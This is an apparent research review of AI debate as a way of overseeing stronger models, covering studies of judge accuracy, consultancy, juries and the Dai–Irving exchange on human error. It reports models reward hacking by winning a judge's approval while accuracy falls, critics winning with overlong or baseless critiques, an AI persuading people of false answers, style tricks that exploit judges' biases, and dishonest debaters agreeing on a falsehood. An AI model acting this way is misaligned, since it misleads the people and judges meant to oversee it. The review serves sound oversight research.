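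In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the model judge less accurate. Michael points out that this judge was too easy to exploit, because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The self-play study led by Arnesen, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, therefore trained a calibrated judge, one whose confidence matches how often it is right. It also trained the debaters to win instead of just selecting their best arguments. Stronger debaters still made the judge more accurate.

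Both studies relied on a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different version of the story undetected. Human judges usually erred because the correct side had made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations. A more skilled debater finds better quotations, and the text usually contains more good ones for the right answer. In the scanner debate, neither side has a hidden text to search, so there is no similar reason for skill to favour the truth.

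### Persuasion when nobody argues back

Experiments with people show that when an AI argues without an opponent, arguing for the truth can give it only a small advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an advisor. In the first experiment, the advisor was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, even if that meant saying false things.

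On the last of the five questions, the AI always disagreed with the participant. It was right about half the time and persuaded 79% of the 123 participants. It persuaded 76% of them when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were right 51% of the time before this conversation and 47% after it, but they became much more confident.

Those participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and this affected whom they trusted. Across the experiments, people with this feedback followed a consistently correct AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without such feedback, which is never available on conceptual questions, people followed the correct AI 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, and the researchers describe the two as equally persuasive.

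In another experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which language models persuaded people of true and false statements more effectively than human participants did, and influenced political opinions as effectively as expert debaters did.

The truth had some advantage when participants had been very confident of their original answers. Someone who knows a subject well may notice when an argument for the wrong answer doesn't fit what they know. But the first experiment deliberately ended with a question on which the participant had little confidence, so its success rates are probably higher than an AI would achieve on most topics.

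These experiments resemble consultancy more than debate. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out the errors, and two equally persuasive debaters might have offset each other's influence. The experiments do show that an AI can be persuasive without having a good case. They also give a reason to be careful about debates between unequal models, since a weak opponent may leave the judge in much the same position as these participants.

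### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A critic is most useful if it notices errors that the judge would miss. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this without hiding any text from the judge. They describe earlier results in such settings as weak or null, so it was unclear whether debate helps a judge who has all the information but is less capable than the debaters.

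In their version, one model proposes a solution, another says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. This is less adversarial than a debate with assigned sides, because the critic can agree with the proposer. The comparison is a form of consultancy where the proposer defends its own answer and no critic responds. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles in which a model must work out a hidden grid exactly.

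One study tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge and scored the judge with macro-F1, which combines how well it recognises correct and incorrect solutions. Debate improved the score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three pairings, although one of those gains was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference in the other two. Where debate helped, the judge mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points.

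Two conditions separated the successes from the failures:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after the critic had spoken. Adding a round of rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that they don't know whether the same conditions apply to tasks that no program can check.

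Both conditions are harder to meet on conceptual questions. To find out whether a critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers, researchers need to know the right answers. They could use the LMCA ratings to find out whether the critic agrees with experts about single arguments more often than the judge does, but that is a weaker test. It is also harder for the judge to check the critic's claims. If a critic says a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through the program with that input, but there is no such test for an intuition about survival.

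### Training debaters to win

Most of these experiments used models that had already finished training. Training models through debate adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high rewards without doing what the rewards were meant to encourage. In judge hacking, a debater does this by exploiting the judge's errors. A judge might misjudge only a few debates at first, but training will make whatever won those debates more common.

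In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human scorers used in RLHF. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share that accepted it. In the debate version, a copy of the solver wrote a critique before the judge gave its verdicts, and this critic's reward was the share that rejected the solution. In these two versions, the researchers used an answer key only to measure what was happening.

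Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to win the judge's approval in ways that didn't depend on being right. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
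| Rewards from the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the right answers. The gain of two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Developers without the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues achieved this only by restricting the critic. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players. They contrast their results with concurrent research on easier problems, where the solver's accuracy rose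 but the critic increasingly won with baseless criticism.

The rewards also mattered more than the instructions. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions. Early in training they often did, but by the end they rarely conceded anything, because they earned rewards only when the judge rejected the solution. In another test, the solver was told to give wrong answers but learned to solve the problems instead, because that was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a model that had acquired bad aims in training might behave differently from one merely given bad instructions.

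In early trials, allowing draws gave results similar to or worse than training without a critic, even though a draw could have let the judge say "not settled". Giving the solver an extra turn to answer the critique did help when the researchers made the judge weaker. This is compatible with what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals, because they studied models that were already trained and left open whether rebuttals are useful in training.

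Another experiment used the answer key to train the critic either to label solutions as right or wrong or to convince the judge of the right verdict. The critic learned to label solutions accurately, but it improved only slowly at convincing the judge. So even in mathematics, being able to tell that a solution is wrong can give a critic little advantage in persuading a judge.

On maths problems, a debater can win honestly by finding the right answer. It is less clear what training would do on conceptual questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones when there is no objective answer. Training rewards whatever helps a debater win. If it is simpler to learn which positions are easy to defend than which are true, debaters that choose their own answers will drift towards the easily defended ones, and their win rates will look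 the same as if they had learned to choose true ones.

### Asking the debaters to agree

If the problem is that debaters try to win, one remedy is to stop rewarding them for winning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces competitive debate with a procedure based on human mediation. Two models answer a question separately. If they disagree, they look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads it and decides.

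The researchers tested this with two pairs of models and two weak judges, using 620 expert-level exam questions that exactly one model in a pair initially answered correctly.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both models argue separately, without interacting | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better model of each pair, without a judge | 64.6% |

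Debate did about as well as tossing a coin to choose between the two models' answers. Disagreement resolution did almost 13 points better, but most of that improvement came from one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, which reached 67.6%, compared with 64.9% for Kimi alone. The other pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, reached only 56.5% with disagreement resolution. The judge did better, at 59.3%, when those two models argued separately without seeing each other's reasoning.

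The judge had little influence on the result in the new procedure. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted the two models' answer on 605 of the 607 questions where they reached agreement. The result therefore depended almost entirely on which model switched answers. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, compared with 46% for Claude, so the final answer was usually Claude's. A model that rarely switches has an advantage in this procedure whether or not it is right. Models that adopted or kept a wrong answer were usually still confident in it.

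Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both models settle on the wrong answer. They found that the procedure's advantage disappeared with stronger judges, who did slightly better with debate. They also assume that the models are generally honest and follow instructions. This is a serious limitation, because debate is supposed to work even when a model tries to mislead the judge. Two dishonest models could agree on a false answer, and this judge would almost certainly accept it.

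A conceptual question has no answer key that would reveal an agreement trap. Identifying the crux would still help a judge know what to concentrate on. In the scanner debate, the crux is whether survival can depend on what happens to someone else. The models could state the crux, give the best argument on each side, and report which answer each of them favours, without having to agree. Neither would then have a reason to exaggerate, and the judge would still see the disagreement that a forced consensus would hide.

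## What the judge's beliefs and biases do to the verdict

A judge who already thinks that the replica is the same woman will probably still think so after the debate, and this needn't be a mistake. Suppose the judge gives yes an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, and then hears arguments that favour no by 2 to 1. The odds fall to 2 to 1, so yes still has a 67% chance and the judge says yes. A second judge who started at 40% drops to 25% and says no. Both reasoned correctly, and their verdicts differ only because their initial beliefs did. The verdicts alone don't show that the arguments moved both judges towards no. Asking each judge for a probability before and after the debate would show this.

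A prior belief does more damage if it also changes how strong the arguments seem. The first judge may find the last objection in the scanner debate weak mainly because it supports no. If this leads the judge to think the arguments favour yes by 2 to 1, the judge's confidence in yes rises from 80% to 89%. A judge with the opposite belief and the same bias would become surer of no.

If debates only confirmed what judges already believed, the verdicts would look reliable but be useless as evidence, like those of the judge who picks X 80% of the time whether or not it is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku's steady verdicts on moral dilemmas could simply reflect what it already believed. To test whether debates do more than confirm existing beliefs, experimenters can choose judges with opposite beliefs and see who changes their mind.

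### Judges who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments of this kind with 507 people. Each person first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong choices roughly equal. Each person then chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for some research and gave up on the idea. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In one debate, the copy arguing for the true statement pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers, and the other replied that you can't ban something that doesn't exist.

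In the basic debate experiment, the 92 judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate judges happened to start below 50%, so even random second guesses would have improved their score. It is more informative to count who switched:

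| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People changed their minds more often after talking to a consultant than after a debate, but they switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. After a debate, they were three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one.

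Judges with the right general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2% accuracy, and those with the wrong one from 20.0% to 44.4%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, with fewer than 50 people in each group. Even if both changes are real, the judges who started with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right.

These debates could supply facts. A judge who has never heard of Concorde learns that it existed, and the specific question becomes easy. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when the judge lacks information, and less when it has to overturn a belief. For their result to carry over to conceptual questions, an argument new to the judge would have to work like a fact the judge didn't know. This seems plausible for the objection that the machine could make two copies, which will be new to many people, but less plausible for a philosopher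 who already knows the arguments. The new arguments would also have to favour the true side on average, and nobody can check whether they do. The researchers left out subjective questions because a change of mind on such a question wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
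|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of the models had probably been trained on the facts, so a debate could add little.

In another version, the instructions told each model which general belief to hold. When the final question was about a related point in the same subject, debates pushed Claude Sonnet 4 judges further towards their assigned beliefs, as useless debates would. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% among judges with the right belief and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% among those with the wrong belief. Average accuracy stayed at about 51%, which hid both changes. A consultant instead moved both groups towards 50%.

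Not every model behaved like this. Gemini 2.5 Pro also became more accurate when it started with the wrong belief, going from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions asked the model to judge from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the arguments were good enough, so Sonnet may simply have been acting out the view it was assigned.

A model judging a conceptual question will already have an opinion from training. The Sonnet result carries over if such opinions affect the model in the same way as assigned ones. Experimenters could look for the same pattern without an answer key by assigning opposite beliefs to copies of a model, having them judge the same debates, and seeing whether the copies move apart or towards the same answer. If they converge, the debates are doing more than confirming the copies' prior beliefs, though the copies may be converging on the answer that is easier to defend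 rather than the correct one.

### COVID-19 and climate change

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. Debate and consultancy had 448 sessions each.

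| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap exists because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept it only 39.5% of the time. The 5-point gap for sceptics could be due to chance.

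Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, on which lower is better and always saying "50%" scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate (0.231) and worse than that after consultancy (0.335).

In the table, mainstream and sceptical judges were almost equally accurate before the debates, at 64% and 62%, so their general outlook had little effect on how often they were right about specific claims. The experiment is good evidence that debate can help judges of either outlook, but much weaker evidence that it can overcome a belief that leads them directly to the wrong answer. The supersonic aircraft experiment tested that better, because judges with the wrong general belief were only 20% accurate before the debates.

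The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added human judges on climate change. Across COVID-19 and climate change, judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges given the participants' backgrounds and beliefs in their instructions reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. So assigning a belief to a model doesn't always make it a poor judge.

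The common ground between the two groups was probably important. A sceptic who distrusts health officials can still accept that a study measured how many particles got through a mask. For debate to work as well on a conceptual question, judges with opposite views would need similar common ground. In the scanner debate they have logic, and perhaps the intuition that two separate people can't be the same person. But they have no study to consult on whether survival can depend on what happens to someone else.

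### Verdicts that depend on how a debater argues

Even a judge with no opinion about the answer can have habits that a debater could exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. Four debates were ordinary, and in 64 others one side argued in a style that exploits a known bias, such as the tendency to trust longer or more technical-sounding arguments. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story.

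On average, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the manipulative style, which was the true side as often as the false side. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant on its own. If the true side would otherwise win 60% of debates, a shift of 8.6 points towards the false side would reduce that to 51.4%, hardly better than chance.

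The effect in real AI debates could be larger or smaller than the one Liu and colleagues measured. They kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so an average attempt might have a smaller effect. They also manipulated only one side at a time, and if both debaters used the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel. But they told the models which styles to use, and debaters that train against a judge for a long time might find something more effective.

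When asked afterwards, only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side. Those judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Spotting the bias may have made them less likely to choose that side, or they may have rejected it for other reasons and then found it easier to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This may be another bias, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The culprits may have been easier to identify in the stories where it spoke first. In the earlier debates on moral dilemmas, an AI judge tended to favour whoever spoke second.

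Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to physical evidence, though they haven't tested whether this would help. People who are good at solving mysteries may focus on it anyway.

Extending the main result to conceptual questions takes fewer assumptions than extending the others. Researchers can measure a shift towards the manipulated side without knowing who committed the crime, so they could repeat the experiment on questions in ethics. They would probably find a shift there too, unless people somehow become less sensitive to style when they have less other information to judge by.

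The benefit of physical evidence is harder to reproduce. The nearest substitute may be points that judges can check for themselves, such as whether a critique misstates the position it attacks or whether two claims contradict each other. Focusing on these points would help only if the true side tends to have more of them. The two-copies objection in the scanner debate is one such point, but by the last objection the judge has nothing left to check and must rely on intuition, which is when style might matter most.

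### Why one judge may not be enough

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) wrote about judge hacking in protocols that split a claim into smaller ones. As Carro and colleagues describe their argument, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce this danger. They also consider it crucial how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, which average accuracy doesn't reveal.

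Suppose a debater can steer the debate towards any of 1,000 small questions, and the judge gets ten of them wrong. The judge is 99% accurate on average, but a debater who knows those ten can win with a false answer every time. Now suppose three judges vote, and each gets an independent random 1% wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two judges fail on the same question, which happens on about 0.03% of questions, so usually on none of the 1,000. But if all three judges make the same ten errors, the debater can exploit the jury as easily as one judge.

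The same thing limits how much a jury can improve ordinary accuracy. Suppose every judge is right 60% of the time. In the middle column of this table, all errors are independent. In the last column, the judges share a prejudice that makes all of them wrong on 30% of questions, and their errors on the rest are independent.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if errors are independent | Majority is right with a shared prejudice |
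|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 66% |
| 7 | 71% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% |

With three or seven judges, it is hard to tell whether their errors are independent or come from a shared prejudice. Adding more judges removes the independent errors, but it can never raise accuracy above 70% if the judges share the prejudice.

Voting can also make the verdict less accurate. If each judge is right only 44% of the time, as the people with the wrong general belief were after their debates, a majority of 101 independent judges will be right about 13% of the time. On a conceptual question, nobody knows whether the judges are more likely to be right than wrong.

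### What happened when judges voted or conferred

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. Simple majorities were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any method the researchers tried with people. Much of this accuracy came from the debates rather than from combining votes, since about 61% of individual judges were correct afterwards.

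The group's accuracy depended heavily on what its members believed at the start. After the debate, simple majorities were right 83% of the time if most members had started with the right general belief, and 42% of the time if most had started with the wrong one. Someone choosing a jury for a conceptual question can't select people with the right belief, because nobody knows which belief that is. The best available option may be to include people from every side, though this wouldn't necessarily make the jury accurate.

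Weighting votes by confidence helped because confident people were right more often. Of those who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right. Weighting would help on conceptual questions only if confident people were right more often there too. They might not be, if someone who has just learned of the scanner puzzle is surer of the answer than someone who has studied it for years.

Letting people discuss the debate before deciding gave no further benefit. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71.

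Discussion could do harm when all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed with the right general belief and others with the wrong one. In groups of three, outnumbered judges with the right belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time, even though the judges with the right belief had been more confident. In groups of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Forcing the groups to agree did more harm, reducing accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

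Carro and colleagues offer two explanations. The wrong views may have been more persuasive, or the judges with wrong beliefs may have held on to them more firmly. Once the researchers controlled for confidence, the difference in groups of three could have been due to chance.

The pattern reversed when the group contained different models. In groups of seven, 11.1% of outnumbered judges with the right belief gave up the correct answer and 27.8% of those with the wrong belief adopted it. Discussion raised the accuracy of these groups from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges also had different personal backgrounds in their instructions, so the mixture of models may not be the cause.

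This benefit would carry over to conceptual questions only if the models were wrong about them for different reasons. There is some evidence that models share errors even on questions with known answers. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether small models could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the best was right 89.55% of the time. Three judges that accurate with independent errors would reach about 97% by voting, but the best jury of three beat the best single model by only 0.06 points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer as another judge model on 82 of the 83 questions where that model was confident and wrong. When all four models disagree with the answer key, the key may sometimes be wrong, but this can't usually be the reason if the keys are reliable.

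Model judges also tend to make one kind of mistake more than the other. In 14 of the 20 settings that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the judge's errors were acceptances of wrong solutions. A jury could compensate by accepting a solution only if every member accepts it. But finding out which kind of error is more common requires an answer key, and a judge of conceptual arguments might instead err more often by rejecting correct ones.

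Agreement among judges can even be a reason to doubt the verdict. *When Consensus Acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court known for a rule that a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. Each extra vote for guilt is further evidence if judges err independently, as the standard theory of juries assumes. But if something could have influenced the whole panel, a unanimous vote may be a sign that it did. Five copies of one model agreeing about the scanner case should count as little more than one vote. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the judges were people who had started on opposite sides and settled on one answer only after the debate. Their prior beliefs couldn't explain the agreement, though a mistake that almost everyone makes still could.

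## Whether human judgement is a good enough foundation

A mistake that almost everyone makes is especially dangerous in debate, because when nobody can check the answer, the outcome depends entirely on human judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute describes scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. If people get the easier problems wrong, their errors carry over into the answer to the harder one.

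*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a hypothetical computation, M, that goes through every possible argument and counterargument. A human judge, or a model imitating one, decides every path. If a debater has ten possible statements on each turn, a six-turn debate has a million paths, so M is far too large to run. Debate is meant to reach M's answer faster, because strong debaters can foresee how the other paths would go.

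A verdict is then trustworthy if the debate gives the same answer as M and M's answer is true. The proofs about obfuscated arguments cover only the first condition. Random human errors have little effect on M's answer because they tend to cancel out over many judgements. But if most people get some small question wrong for the same reason, asking more people won't correct the error.

M could also be wrong even if people judge every small question well. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument, as when an experienced researcher senses which project will work. A false claim could also be accepted if a word changes meaning between branches. In the scanner debate, "survives" might mean "someone remembers her life" in one branch and "her body goes on living" in another. A judge who sees one branch at a time could approve both. Buhl and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent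 this.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in trial debates. Researchers can compare the judgements with the correct answers where these are known, and look for known biases where they are not. But people may have biases that nobody has discovered, and it is unclear how many errors would be acceptable. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements of their argument to meet.

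### Wei Dai on unfamiliar questions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, thinks the problem is more fundamental than a list of biases. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question, or when they face situations unlike anything they have learned from. A machine-learning system may respond to a strange input with a confident, more or less random answer, whereas a person can sometimes notice that the case is strange, feel confused, and start to reason about it. Dai's examples include whether insects and learning algorithms deserve moral concern.

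This ability is very slow. People have worked on some philosophical problems for thousands of years without solving them for good, and one person could spend a lifetime on a problem without being entitled to much confidence in an answer. A proof can end a dispute in mathematics, but Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of debate would be enough to settle every philosophical question. He compares philosophy to a computer that can keep revising its answer. The computer succeeds if it eventually stops at the right answer, but nobody can tell from its current answer whether it will revise again.

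Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: people propose arguments, they evaluate them, and what they have heard gradually changes how they do both. An AI might learn to evaluate arguments from human ratings, as the judge trained on Cooper's ratings did, and developers could then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thinks this might work but sees no way to be confident that leaving out the other two parts is safe. There is little data on how people come up with new arguments, and nobody can directly observe how a philosopher's standards change.

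Debate makes this more urgent because debaters choose what the judge has to think about. They could lead the judge to unfamiliar questions gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose. A judge who has never considered such a question may give a confused answer or need far more time than the protocol allows. A model imitating the judge could also fail, since it has no examples of how people answer such questions.

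### The exchange with the Institute

Dai raised this worry with the Institute in May 2025, after it published the safety case sketch. Irving, who was working there by then, broadly agreed. He hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when a debate asks people questions too different from the ones they normally answer well. He conceded that if the most important questions are all like that, the protocol won't be competitive, meaning that developers who want answers will have a reason to use something less safe. Dai replied that this was exactly his concern.

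One of Irving's colleagues pointed out that the sketch already partly addresses the problem by keeping the questions asked in deployment similar to those in training and by continuing to train throughout. Dai answered that people could also meet unfamiliar questions during training, and that keeping the questions similar sounded hard.

Irving's other suggestion was to replace some human judgement with formal theories. People would check a theory on familiar questions, then rely more on code and proofs for unfamiliar ones. Dai objected that philosophy moves too slowly for anyone to become confident in such a theory quickly. He said that several formal solutions had looked right at first but turned out to be flawed, such as decision theory and Solomonoff induction, a mathematical account of ideal prediction that favours simple explanations. He knew of no formal solution to a philosophical problem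 that had held up over time.

Irving thought both of Dai's examples had held up in the way that Newtonian physics has. Newton's theory is wrong, but it still works for bridges and most spacecraft. Dai asked whether a theory like that was good enough to build into an AI. People can see that these philosophical theories fail on some questions, but they can't say exactly where the theories are reliable. An AI that used Newton's laws to answer every question in physics would make disastrous mistakes, especially if an opponent could choose the questions.

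Irving answered that people can know the limits of a theory before they have a better one. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, 56 years before Einstein explained why. If AIs had worked out a better theory but couldn't convince people of it, a debate might still establish that the old theory doesn't settle a particular question, which is easier than establishing the new one. People would then have to do without some of what the AIs know. Irving accepted that this would be fatal if people needed the better theory in order to survive, for example in a contest between hostile AIs.

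The comparison with physics supports Dai's argument as well as Irving's. Telescope observations showed that Newton's theory was failing, and would have done so whatever people found intuitive. The usual evidence against a decision theory is a puzzle in which it recommends something that seems foolish. That evidence comes from human judgement, so if people share a mistaken intuition, they may misjudge where the theory fails. Contradictions are more reliable signs of failure, but not every bad theory contradicts itself.

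A colleague of Irving's objected to singling out philosophy. The colleague argued that some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, and that these will cause trouble in technical subjects sooner than in philosophy, so a good solution should work for any subject. Other questions, including ethics and most of decision theory in the colleague's view, have no true answer, and people have to weigh their intuitions and decide what they want. The colleague thought it would be terrible to make those decisions in the wrong way, but saw that as a separate problem from getting debate to work.

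This reply depends on there being no moral truth, which moral realists deny. Even if the reply is right, an AI company might run a debate on an ethical question and treat the verdict as an answer. Dai had also described human philosophy as "path dependent", because people accept bad ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. If ethics is about what people would want after reflection, debaters who can steer that reflection are a threat even if there is no independent moral truth.

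Irving and Dai ended the exchange in disagreement. Irving thought it more likely than Dai did that people could make progress on the hard philosophy if they had to. He also expected more benefit than Dai did from AI on other problems if the philosophical ones had to wait, though he said he wasn't confident of either view. Dai thought decision theory was in a much worse state than Irving's comparison with physics implied. A year later, Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, still discussed whether people need to understand how philosophy works before they can trust AIs with philosophical questions.

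They disagree partly about which problems can wait. A company can use AI to find bugs without first settling on a theory of personal identity, but it has to decide how much risk to accept from its next model before releasing it.

### Allowing for a small fraction of errors

Irving soon published the kind of protocol he had mentioned to Dai. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. More exactly, if we draw a question at random from some distribution μ, which says how common each question is, then

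P(the human answer is wrong) ≤ ε.

Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to stop her. Bob first picks a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate relies on a human answer to one of those questions, he can replace it with any answer he likes, without having to show that the human answer was wrong. When both sides play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would survive every set of errors of that size.

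Suppose Alice claims that a certain test detects deception in AI models. She has three lines of evidence, each resting on three human judgements, and people side with her on all nine. Suppose also that there are 100 questions in total, all equally common, so that each 1% of ε lets Bob change one answer. The result depends on how the nine judgements combine:

| What the claim needs | Answers Bob must change | Alice wins if ε is |
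|---|---|---|
| All nine judgements | 1 | below 1% |
| Two of the three lines, each with two of its three judgements | 4 | below 4% |
| Any one judgement | 9 | below 9% |

In the middle row, Bob has to defeat two lines of evidence, and each takes two changes. If ε is 3%, he can defeat only one, so Alice wins. In the top row, Bob needs only one change, so Alice loses even though everyone agreed with her at every step.

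Alice's loss doesn't show that the claim is false. An overseer could run the protocol again with Alice defending the opposite answer. If she loses both times, the overseer should report that a small amount of human error could decide the question. Alice would probably lose both times in the scanner debate, because both answers depend on how people judge its last objection, and she can't win with either if Bob can change that one judgement.

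### Which questions count towards the fraction

The example assumed 100 equally common questions. With 1,000, Bob could change 30 answers at an ε of 3%. That is more than the nine that matter, so Alice would lose in every row of the table. The rarer the questions in a debate, the easier it is for Bob to reject all of them.

Dai made this point with an extreme case. Suppose an oracle can correctly determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program. Bob can change all of those answers, so Alice can't win unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

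Irving distinguishes between the questions people normally receive and those that trained debaters end up asking them. If the fraction in the assumption about human error refers to normal questions, the assumption is fairly plausible, but Bob can throw out almost any debate on an unusual subject. If it refers to the debaters' questions, Alice has a better chance of winning, but the assumption is much harder to believe because the debaters may have learned to ask questions that people get wrong. For conceptual questions, the protocol is therefore likely either to be safe but rarely give an answer, or to give informative answers that depend on an assumption nobody has checked.

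Dai also asked how anyone would choose ε without true answers to compare with the human ones. Irving offered two methods. Researchers could have larger teams of experts spend more time on some questions and see how often the answers change. This would reveal careless mistakes, but not those the experts share. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the AI stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". If progress stops at 4% and the developers settle on 3%, they have learned how cautious the AI can be while remaining useful, but people might still be wrong on 10% of the questions.

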